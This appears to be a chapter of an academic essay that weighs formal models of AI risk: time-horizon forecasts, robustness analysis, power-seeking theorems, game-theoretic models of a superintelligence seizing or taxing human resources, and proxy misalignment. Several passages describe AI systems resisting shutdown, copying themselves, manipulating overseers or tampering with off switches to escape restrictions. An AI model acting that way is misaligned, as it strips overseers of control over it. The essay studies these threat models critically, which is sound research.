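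The two are scoring different predictions. Mowshowitz looks at how much AI, including unreleased models, speeds up research at one company. Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecast implied. Real tasks are messier than METR's, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the real tasks lasting two to four hours. Both could be right, since research could speed up a good deal while agents remain unreliable at long tasks, because people can hand over only the parts that AI does well.

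Even a clear miss can be hard to interpret, because it shows that at least one of the assumptions behind a prediction is wrong but not which. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon in August 2025 was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that AI 2027's graph showed 4 hours by the end of that year, and called this strong evidence against shrinking doubling times. It was evidence against the line on the graph, but that line had not come from the model, whose simulations covered a wide range of dates. The error could also have been in the starting point, the first doubling time or the extra acceleration from AI research.

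It is just as easy to assume too slow a rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses forecasts that a METR researcher made at the start of 2026, when the trend since 2019 pointed to a 50 per cent horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and the forecasts already looked much too low. That result is a reason to doubt the slow doubling time, but it gives little support for shrinking doubling times over a constant one of 89 days, because those two curves had barely separated by then.

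Forecasters can't tell whether the doubling time is fixed or shrinking until the two curves differ by more than the measurement error. With AI 2027's starting values, a fixed doubling time gives five doublings in 22.5 months and a shrinking one gives about six and a half, which makes the time horizon about three times as long. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, so a threefold difference could be too small to detect reliably.

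## What follows when models agree, and when they contradict each other?

Agreement between models deserves more or less confidence depending on the assumptions they share. The five sets of growth assumptions in the last section all imply that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month between 10 and 25 months after the release of Opus 4.6. The result therefore seems not to depend on which set is right. But all five assume that the horizon keeps doubling, so they would all be wrong if progress stalled.

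### Truth from false models

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed that ecologists could learn from models that are all false by studying a problem with several that simplify it differently. A result that follows from all of them probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*, and call a result *robust* if it still holds when modellers replace some of the assumptions behind it.

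Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains the method with the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

Here $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ is the number of predators. The prey multiply at a rate $r$, and the predators die at a rate $m$. The parameter $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators each catch supports. Both populations rise and fall forever around averages of $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey.

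Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. With the invented values $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, there are on average 100 predators and 500 prey before spraying. If the pesticide lowers $r$ to 0.8 and raises $m$ to 0.7, the averages become 80 predators and 700 prey. The prey increase because the pesticide also kills their predators. Ecologists call this the *Volterra principle*.

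The model falsely assumes that prey without predators would multiply without limit. If the habitat can hold only 2,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, so they came from that assumption. The Volterra principle still holds with this limit. The pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700, and it cuts the predators from 75 to 52. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds if each predator can eat only a limited amount.

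Modellers then look for the structure that produces the result in every model. In this case, the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg concludes that where that structure exists, and other things are equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Anyone applying this to a particular lake has to find out whether the structure exists there and whether anything else interferes.

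Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that comparing models is no substitute for data. If at least one model in a set is true, a result they all share must be true. But modellers usually know that every model in the set is false, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is true. Weisberg accepts that agreement alone doesn't confirm a result. He thinks the support comes from earlier evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can represent a certain kind of thing, which he calls *low-level confirmation*. Biologists have such evidence for equations about animal populations, but nobody has it for models of superintelligence, so a result those models share starts with much less support.

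### Which assumptions to vary

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend the method in economics, where modellers often spend their time deriving a known result from slightly different assumptions. They sort assumptions by the job each one does:

- *Substantial assumptions* describe the causes that the modeller wants to study, and the modeller hopes that they are true.
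- *Galilean assumptions* set other causes aside, as when a physicist ignores friction.
- *Tractability assumptions* are there only to make the mathematics solvable.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one place. It has two identical regions, with farm workers who cannot move and factory workers who can. Industry clusters in one region if large-scale production saves enough money, firms have enough market power, and transport is cheap enough. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists instead made transport costs rise linearly with distance and still found that industry clusters.

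The melting is absurd, but it is reasonable to assume that transport costs money. Someone who trusts that assumption more than the melting should therefore become more confident in the result when they learn that it doesn't depend on the melting. This is the core of Kuorikoski and colleagues' defence, and it answers Orzack and Sober, who treated each model as true or false as a whole.

Finding that a result is not robust can be informative too. Krugman had assumed that farm goods cost nothing to move. When other economists added that cost, they found that industry could stay spread out even when manufactured goods were cheap to transport. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this revealed another cause, which Krugman's Galilean assumption had hidden.

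They add that robustness has no value if the substantial assumptions have no empirical merit, because it then shows only that some abstract objects resemble one another.

### The same toolbox

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and call it "a method of discovery rather than confirmation". One of their examples is Horn's model of how the trees in a forest change over time. Horn checked that his result survived without the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but the model still contained other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that some false assumptions always remain, and that the result may depend on them. They also doubt that models are independent, since modellers draw on the same toolbox and tend to choose assumptions that deliver the result they want.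 They would rather test the Volterra principle by intervening in a real population. If the prey increased, they think that would be good evidence for the principle, and robustness would add nothing to it.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model contains false assumptions. If one false assumption disqualified a model, a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant could not represent gravity at all. They count two false assumptions as independent if modellers have no prior reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Rival researchers also have an incentive to show that each other's results are fragile. Modellers have derived the Volterra principle both from equations about whole populations and from computer simulations of individual animals, and the two methods need quite different simplifications.

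This reply defends the Volterra principle well, but it is less helpful to a field whose members all start from the same assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly share that worry. They concede that if nobody in a field ever questions its core assumptions, no amount of robustness analysis will bring the field closer to finding the real causes.

Panjwani and Lehtinen summarise a more practical objection from the philosopher Chiara Lisciandra, who argues that modellers can seldom replace one assumption and leave the rest of the model alone. Krugman's iceberg assumption, for example, fits neatly with the particular utility function he gave to consumers, and the economists who dropped it changed the utility function as well. If the result survives both changes, their effects might have cancelled out, and if it fails, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

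### Are the power-seeking theorems independent?

The power-seeking results look robust. Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar all derived a tendency to avoid shutdown from different assumptions about the agent, so the tendency doesn't depend on perfectly optimal choice.

But all three results come from counting rearranged goals or settings, with shutdown as one outcome among several. Thorstad's Dreamland varies that assumption, and the tendency reverses. The way of counting outcomes is what Kuorikoski and colleagues call a substantial assumption. Thorstad disputes that it is a good guide to the goals of real machines, so the agreement of three theorems that share it gives him no reason to change his mind.

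A more independent model would reach the same conclusion without counting goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016) presents a model that comes close, since it examines a single agent with a given goal. However, its conclusion is about taking resources, whereas the theorems of Turner and Tadepalli and of Krakovna and Kramar are about shutdown, so it can't show that their results are robust.

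### An agent that doesn't care about a region

Models that disagree can be more useful than models that agree. Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, argue that mutually inconsistent models of one target can still give coherent information about it because they share structure. The differences between models are also informative. If two valid arguments reach conflicting conclusions about the same situation, at least one has a false premise, and comparing the premises shows what someone would need to find out.

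Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has a single agent with a utility function. The universe is divided into separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to what happens in each. It can spend resources on acting in a region and may get resources back. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region where people live. Its best plan will still include acting there if it can take more resources from the region than it spends and the surplus would help it elsewhere.

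In this model, people are part of the region's contents and can't bargain, run away or stop working. The result also doesn't settle how the agent will use the region. An agent indifferent to trees would gain by stripping a forest where nothing valuable would grow back, but it might harvest a slow-growing timber plantation for centuries. What happens to the people therefore depends on whether the agent gains more by using them up at once or by preserving them for continued use.

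### An agent that needs zinc

The economist Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. His superintelligence also gives human welfare no weight. It might, for example, want to make as many paperclips as possible and need zinc that belongs to humans. Thompson considers four games between the AI and humanity, and gives humanity a weaker position in each.

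| Humanity's position | The AI's options | Humanity's options | When humanity avoids the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government can punish the AI | Trade or steal | Punish or do nothing | Punishment costs people less than the theft |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Trade, steal everything or skim a share | Stay, flee or try to punish | The AI is patient enough |
| One AI controls everybody | Trade, steal everything or tax | None | The AI is patient enough |
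| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Trade, steal or ignore people | Produce a surplus or only enough to live on | People produce only enough to live on |

In the first game, the AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it prefers trade to being punished. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. People will punish a theft only if letting it pass would hurt them more than punishing it, so they might tolerate many small thefts.

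The second and third games have the same mathematics. Let $S$ be what the AI gains by taking everything now, $T$ what it gains in each period by taking only a share, and $s$ what it gets in each later period if it has taken everything. Thompson assumes that $s$ is less than $T$, because people who have lost everything will flee to a rival or have little reason to mine zinc. The *discount factor* $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience, as $\gamma$ did for the robot in the doorway. Taking a share for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$, and taking everything is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. The AI takes only a share if

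$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could grab today, and the left-hand side is what it would eventually lose by doing so. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition because a digital mind can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. Thornley and others have suggested that AI with short-term interests would be less likely to resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that in this model a short-sighted AI is the one that takes everything.

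In the fourth game, the AI has no future dealings with humanity to protect. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves, since the AI can't steal what nobody has made. The AI can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI pays in advance as long as it values a gain in the next period at least 80 per cent as much as a gain now. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone but poor.

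This last result depends on the game ending when people deliver the zinc, which leaves the AI no further move. An AI strong enough to take anything it likes could then take back its payment, and adding that move would give it a reason to promise a payment it didn't intend to let people keep.

Thompson concludes that complete confiscation requires enforcement, escape and patience all to fail at once. This is much less reassuring than it may sound. In the third game the AI rules humanity for ever, and Thompson accepts that it might be a slave-owner that provides food, healthcare and education because healthy slaves produce more. Many people who worry about existential catastrophe would count this as one, since humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

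### Legal rights for AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give humans more power than Thompson does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other side. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, and the AI by trying to disempower humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that by default this is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

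In an invented example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1 instead of 0) or not (5 instead of 3).

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AI systems could then trade, so both would have something to lose by fighting. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace by 3, to 6, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still the better response to an attack, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

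Their proposal needs courts whose decisions the AI has some reason to obey, while Thompson's later games assume an AI that no government can punish. But both models rely on trade or production that would be lost if humans were harmed. If the AI could do everything humans do for it at a lower cost, trade would add nothing to its payoff, so peace would again be worth 3 to it and attacking 5.

### Are people worth keeping productive?

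An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI can either seize everything people have, which is worth 100 to it, or tax them 30 a year for ever, starting now. If it gets nothing more after seizing, taxing is better whenever its discount factor is above 0.7. Now suppose the AI could run the seized land, mines and power stations with its own machines, and they yielded 50 a year from the following year. Thompson's condition would then require a discount factor of at least 70/50, or 1.4, which is impossible, so seizing is better however patient the AI is.

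In the last column of the table, the AI instead needs ten years to build the machines and gets nothing during that time. Each figure is the total value to the AI today.

| Discount factor | Tax 30 a year | Seize, then nothing | Seize, then 50 a year | Seize, then 50 a year after a ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75 | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 | 550 | 257 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 100 | 1,050 | 669 |

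With the ten-year gap, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 taxes people, while AIs at 0.6 and 0.95 seize everything. The impatient AI wants the 100 now, and the very patient one is willing to wait for the machines that would replace people. Patience therefore protects people only if they produce more for the AI than those machines would. Otherwise, extra patience makes seizure more attractive.

Thompson's assumption that $s$ is less than $T$ rules out productive replacements. He defends it in a footnote with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc faster than people can, but its computing power would be better used for designing nanomachines or interstellar engineering, so it should leave the mining to people.

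Comparative advantage is a good reason to trade with people who will be there anyway, but it doesn't show that keeping them there is the best use of the land, energy and materials they need. A farmer with a tractor may still have small jobs that a horse could do, but he will sell the horse if its feed costs more than its work earns. Similarly, the AI would compare what people produce, after their upkeep, with what machines could produce from the same resources.

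The threat to flee depends on the same comparison. If the local AI could work the mines better without people, it would lose nothing when they left, and a rival that could do the same would have no reason to welcome them. Trading on credit depends on it too, because Thompson allows the AI to ignore people who produce only for themselves, but not to evict them and mine the zinc itself. The agreement among his last three games is weaker evidence of robustness than their different mechanisms suggest, because all three assume that people mine the zinc.

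Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would behave like Thompson's if leaving people at work gave it the most resources over time, and Thompson's would strip the region if using machines instead gave it more. The models predict different outcomes because they make different assumptions about whether people will remain worth keeping productive. That depends on the costs of machines, energy and human upkeep, which neither proof covers. It may also change over time. An AI that depends on human miners, engineers and power workers today could have strong reasons to protect them until it has built replacements. Thompson's model can't represent that change because its payoffs stay the same in every period.

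Both models also assume that the AI places no value on people. In the example where machines would yield 50 a year immediately, suppose the AI valued people's survival as much as an income of 25 a year. Sparing and taxing them would then be worth 55 a year to it, and would be the better choice at any discount factor above 0.9. The models' agreement is no evidence that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, since neither model varies that assumption.

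Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans own but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humanity could pay it to do less harm, and would have more incentive to find a way to pay as the damage grew. But humanity would have to offer something the AI wants and can't get more easily by itself, and a self-sufficient AI may not want any such thing.

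## Can a model simple enough to solve contain the danger it is about?

Thompson fixed the payoffs in his games, which made them easier to solve but left out the gradual replacement of human miners by machines. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that every model of human extinction by AI faces a severe version of this trade-off between realism and solvability.

### Goodhart's law, taken to the extreme

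Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a ministry ranks schools by exam results, teachers will drill their pupils for the exam, and the results will become a worse guide to what the pupils know. Kovarik and colleagues study *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, the much stronger hypothesis that virtually any goal specification will result in human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme.

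Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this claim is true, and it is weaker than it seems. It concerns only an AI that can optimise without limit, so someone could accept it and still expect that no real AI will ever come close. It also doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. They mean "extinction" literally and prefer "existential" for a version that includes outcomes about as bad.

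They set out one argument for the hypothesis, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a wrongly specified goal will have a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption will kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People may also resist, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
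4. Restrictions will not hold a powerful enough AI, because the world offers many ways around them.

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade somebody outside to carry out its instructions, copy itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something nobody had thought of, such as manipulating its overseer into withdrawing the order.

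### What a model of the rocket has to include

Kovarik and colleagues' story about Alice's rocket shows what it takes to check an argument like this. Bob argues that the rocket points at the Moon's present position, that the Moon will move, and that the rocket is too slow to get there first. A model used to check this has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, and the flight time, but it can leave out gravity and show the Earth as flat.

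The Moon is about 384,000 km away and moves about 1 km a second. At 10 km a second, the rocket would take 38,400 seconds to get there, and the Moon would move about 11 times its own width in that time, so Bob is right about that rocket. At 250 km a second, the flight would take 1,536 seconds. The Moon would move 1,536 km, which is less than its radius of about 1,740 km, so the rocket would still hit it. The answer depends on the Moon's size, which isn't among the three requirements. Such requirements can rule out bad models, but they don't guarantee that the remaining models are good enough.

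VojtaKovarik and Mattsson (2024), in *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?*, stress that such a check tests Bob's argument and not his conclusion, because a fast rocket could still explode or hit a satellite. They limit their claim to "straightforward evaluation", which means modelling the process the argument describes, entering the data and looking at the result. There are other ways to evaluate an argument, and a differently worded argument would need a different model.

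### The conditions

Kovarik and colleagues derive a condition from each premise of the extinction argument. Each condition gives a modeller more to keep track of.

- *Human concerns are not primitive.* A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values. To include that difficulty, a modeller has to build people and their happiness out of smaller parts, and then somehow decide which arrangements of parts count as a happy person.
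- *The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything.* The furniture in a virtual conference room is inert, so a modeller can treat it as a fixed background. If a room contains 30 objects and the AI can dismantle any of them, the model has $2^{30}$ possible rooms, which is more than a billion.
- *Extinction is a possible outcome.* In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a crash might kill the captain, but nothing represents the end of humanity. A model that includes extinction also has to represent what keeps people alive.
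- *The AI can get around restrictions in at least one way.* The model could contain other agents who respond flexibly, but then the AI's best plan depends on theirs. It could let the AI copy itself, so that the number of actors is no longer fixed. It could make the restrictions physical objects that the AI can tamper with, or include something that the AI's designer doesn't know about.

Kovarik and colleagues add that the modeller must at least have tried to represent the real phenomenon accurately. The rules of chess are an accurate model of the game but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

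They would also like the model to be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker are solvable in this sense. The real world is not, though it meets all the other conditions. A model that nobody can solve may still be informative, but it doesn't yield proofs.

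### A recommender that omits well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result that sounds close to Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. In their model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can describe only $J$ of them to a robot, where $J$ is less than $L$. The robot maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in for the human's utility function that depends only on those $J$ attributes:

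$$\max_s\; \tilde{U}(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s_1, \dots, s_L) \le 0, \quad s_i \ge b_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$ and $b_i$ is its minimum. The function $C$ represents limited resources, and it rises whenever any attribute rises, so the robot eventually has to trade one attribute for another.

The example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

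| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles anywhere, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

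They point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since people might have been happy to give up the omitted attribute. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that revenue $r$ and well-being $w$ can add up to at most 10, and that an attribute at level $x$ contributes $1 - 2^{-x}$ to utility. Each increase in an attribute adds less utility than the last, and each equal decrease removes more. With both attributes at 5, total utility is 1.94. It falls to about −30 with $r = 15$ and $w = -5$, and to about −1,022 with $r = 20$ and $w = -10$.

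This result depends on two conditions. If each attribute instead contributes $x$ to utility, the robot can trade well-being for revenue forever without changing the total of 10. And if well-being cannot fall below zero, utility in the original version never falls below about 1 as long as the robot uses all its resources. In general, the theorem requires that a change to the world in any direction, if large enough, is either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the things people forget to mention meet these conditions.

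### How the model fares against the conditions

Kovarik and colleagues cite this model as related work but don't check it against their list, so the verdicts in the table are not theirs.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human concerns are not primitive | No | Well-being is one of the model's basic quantities. |
| The AI can dismantle almost anything | In a crude form | The robot can lower any attribute, but the model assumes that doing so frees useful resources. |
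| Extinction is a possible outcome | Only by relabelling | A modeller could call one attribute "people alive" and set its minimum at zero. |
| The AI can get around restrictions | No | The basic model has no restrictions, and in a later version the robot cannot tamper with its off switch. |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | The proofs establish where any successful optimiser ends up. |

The model can be solved largely because it fails the other tests. Its proxy can leave out well-being but cannot define it wrongly. Kovarik and colleagues mention an AI that is told to maximise the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes include no counterpart to that mistake unless the modeller adds one by hand.

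Defenders can reply that real proxies do leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a robot's reward function to a contract between people, and argues that gaps in both are fundamental and not just the result of poor engineering. But the same paper observes that people take account of what their community regards as wrong, even when the contract doesn't mention it, and urges researchers to build AI that does the same. An AI that had absorbed some of those norms might treat the gaps quite differently from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which ignores everything outside its proxy.

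A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that can reach a highly rewarding goal through an intermediate state, but then spends a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the goal has a reward of 100 but the agent can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 per step, the agent earns far more proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. This is a useful example of a second route to misalignment, but its means and ends are also labelled states, as "shutdown" is in the power-seeking model.

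### The same model as a source of reassurance

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use their model to show how a robot can be useful. The human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. The best proxy contains the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the recommender example, slightly raising revenue or quality adds seven times as much utility per unit of resources as slightly raising diversity or well-being. The original proxy is therefore good until all four attributes reach 5, when the human should switch the robot off.

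The guarantee assumes that the human sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes that nobody could put in the proxy. It also assumes that the robot wastes nothing, that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks, and that the off switch always works. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Citing this result as evidence that regular supervision will keep people safe therefore assumes that the robot cannot get around its restrictions. Whether people use the model to alarm or to reassure, it omits the fourth premise of the extinction argument. Kovarik and colleagues add that repeated correction can itself become a target for the AI, since continual training on people's feedback may teach it to maximise their approval over the long term.

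### Splitting the question

Kovarik and colleagues allow that people might divide the question into independent parts and study each one in a manageable model. *Simulation and adequacy for purpose* (2022) similarly argues that, in science generally, a suitable collection of models may advance understanding when evidence is scarce, even if no single model is sufficient.

The difficulty is in combining the separate models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the robot must not hinder the human's attempts to change its proxy, and they cite the off-switch game at that point. The robot in that game leaves its switch alone because it aims at whatever the human wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot aims only at a high proxy score, and a new proxy could interfere with that. Both results are correct, but they are about different robots, so together they don't prove that supervision works.

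A commenter on VojtaKovarik and Mattsson's post suggests a good way to avoid this mistake: state when each model applies, and admit where there is no model yet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies when a robot has an incomplete goal and can't reach its off switch, and the off-switch game applies when the robot shares the human's goal and can reach the switch. People who fear extinction worry about a robot that has an incomplete goal and can reach the switch. Thornley's theorem covers part of that case. It shows when such a robot would interfere with its switch, but not what would then happen to everything its goal left out.

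Splitting the question also assumes that its parts are separate, but Kovarik and colleagues concede that the difficulty of specifying values is closely tied to that of restricting an AI. An order such as "don't interfere with the switch" is itself a specification and may have loopholes.

### Running a model that nobody can solve

If a simulated world is too complicated for proofs, people can still put an AI in it and watch what it does. Kovarik and colleagues agree that an environment that meets every condition except solvability could be useful for experiments.

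If researchers run an agent 1,000 times in a simulated town and the inhabitants never die out, they can be about 95 per cent confident that this agent wipes out this town in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs. But Extinction-level Goodhart's Law concerns agents that optimise far more powerfully, and testing one would require building it.

*Appendices without specific countermeasures* illustrates the problem with an exaggerated analogy in which aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and try to find out whether humans are dangerous by experimenting on mice. The post's author has much more hope for experiments on small AI models, which seems reasonable because small and large AI systems often share a design and a training method. These experiments can show how a failure begins and whether it becomes more common as agents improve, but not what happens when agents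 become extremely capable.

### Adequate for what?

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker calls a model *adequate for a purpose* in a given kind of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends on the users, their method and their circumstances, as well as on how closely the model resembles its target. For example, an extremely accurate set of equations may explain nothing to people who cannot follow it.

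A model can therefore be good for one purpose and useless for another. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot show how ocean currents will change. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker also considers models that people don't want to test directly, such as one that predicts where radioactive material would go after a breach at a nuclear reactor. Scientists can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success is only weak evidence that the model would be right about the reactor. When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for prediction, she recommends considering an easier but still interesting purpose, such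 as showing that something is possible.

By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is adequate to refute the assumption that better optimisation of an incomplete goal always benefits people, because one coherent counterexample is enough. It is also a good guide to what engineers should find out about a proxy, including how far the omitted attributes can fall and how much harm each further fall would do. It is inadequate for estimating the chance of extinction or showing that an off switch would prevent it.

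Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that Parker's test, adequacy for purpose, can be a poor one when the people who use a model are not those who made it. Her example is a model of data about microbes, but the problem also matters for theorems about AI, which can turn into Pfleiderer's chameleons when people cite them in support of a policy. Readers then have to judge again whether the theorems are adequate for the new purpose.

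### Does "invisible to science" follow?

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, because informative models may be too complex to solve and experiments may require dangerous AI. They present this as a possibility and don't prove it.

The claim about complexity is the weaker half. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas with countless molecules, so a long list of features doesn't by itself make a model unsolvable. Some proofs also need less than solvability in Kovarik and colleagues' sense. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, for example, establish where every successful optimiser ends up without working out the strategy any of them would follow. Somebody might similarly prove that all sufficiently good strategies in a richer model end in extinction, or that some don't, without finding the best one. Nobody has done this in a model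 that meets the other conditions, but that isn't evidence that it can't be done.

The claim about experiments is stronger, because the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation and no safe experiment can test that. But when scientists cannot stage an event, they often learn about it by testing the premises separately, as with the reactor. Observations of deployed AI systems could show, for example, how often developers' proxies leave out something important. No single solvable model is likely to settle the whole argument, but parts of it remain open to both proof and observation.

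Critics may see this as an excuse. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who fear AI catastrophe offer no standard argument to respond to. Kovarik and colleagues at least supply an argument with numbered premises, any of which a critic can attack. But if the danger really were invisible, that would not be evidence that it exists.

The lack of a proof gives sceptics little support either. Suppose somebody puts the probability of the danger at 10 per cent, and thinks researchers would fail to prove it 99 per cent of the time if it were real and always if it were not. Learning that they have failed should lower her estimate only to 9.9 per cent.

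## How does a conditional result become a probability?

Suppose someone accepts the proof that certain premises lead to a catastrophe, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that all the premises are true. The catastrophe happens in every future where they are all true, so its probability must be at least 5 per cent. It may be higher, because the catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false.

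Let $A$ stand for "all the premises are true" and $C$ for the conclusion. The probability of $C$ is the sum of two cases:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

The upright bar means "given that", and $\neg A$ means that at least one premise is false. If the argument is valid, $P(C \mid A)$ is 1. With premises at 5 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if they fail, the total is

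$$1 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.069$$

or 6.9 per cent. The proof supplies only the 1. The other numbers are judgements about the world, and a critic who refutes a premise completely brings the total down to 2 per cent, not to zero. Someone who thought the risk was 50 per cent even without the premises would arrive at 52.5 per cent. A proof from unlikely premises therefore sets a low minimum for the risk and no maximum.

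### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same rule applies to calculations that find a low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for the possibility that the argument has an unnoticed flaw.

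Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The total risk is about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of error, so making the model's calculation more precise would barely change the answer.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never warrant retraction. People also make errors when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model ignored lithium-7's contribution, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

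Physicists faced this problem when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One danger was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis with about 30 steps put this risk at less than two in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven in New York. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

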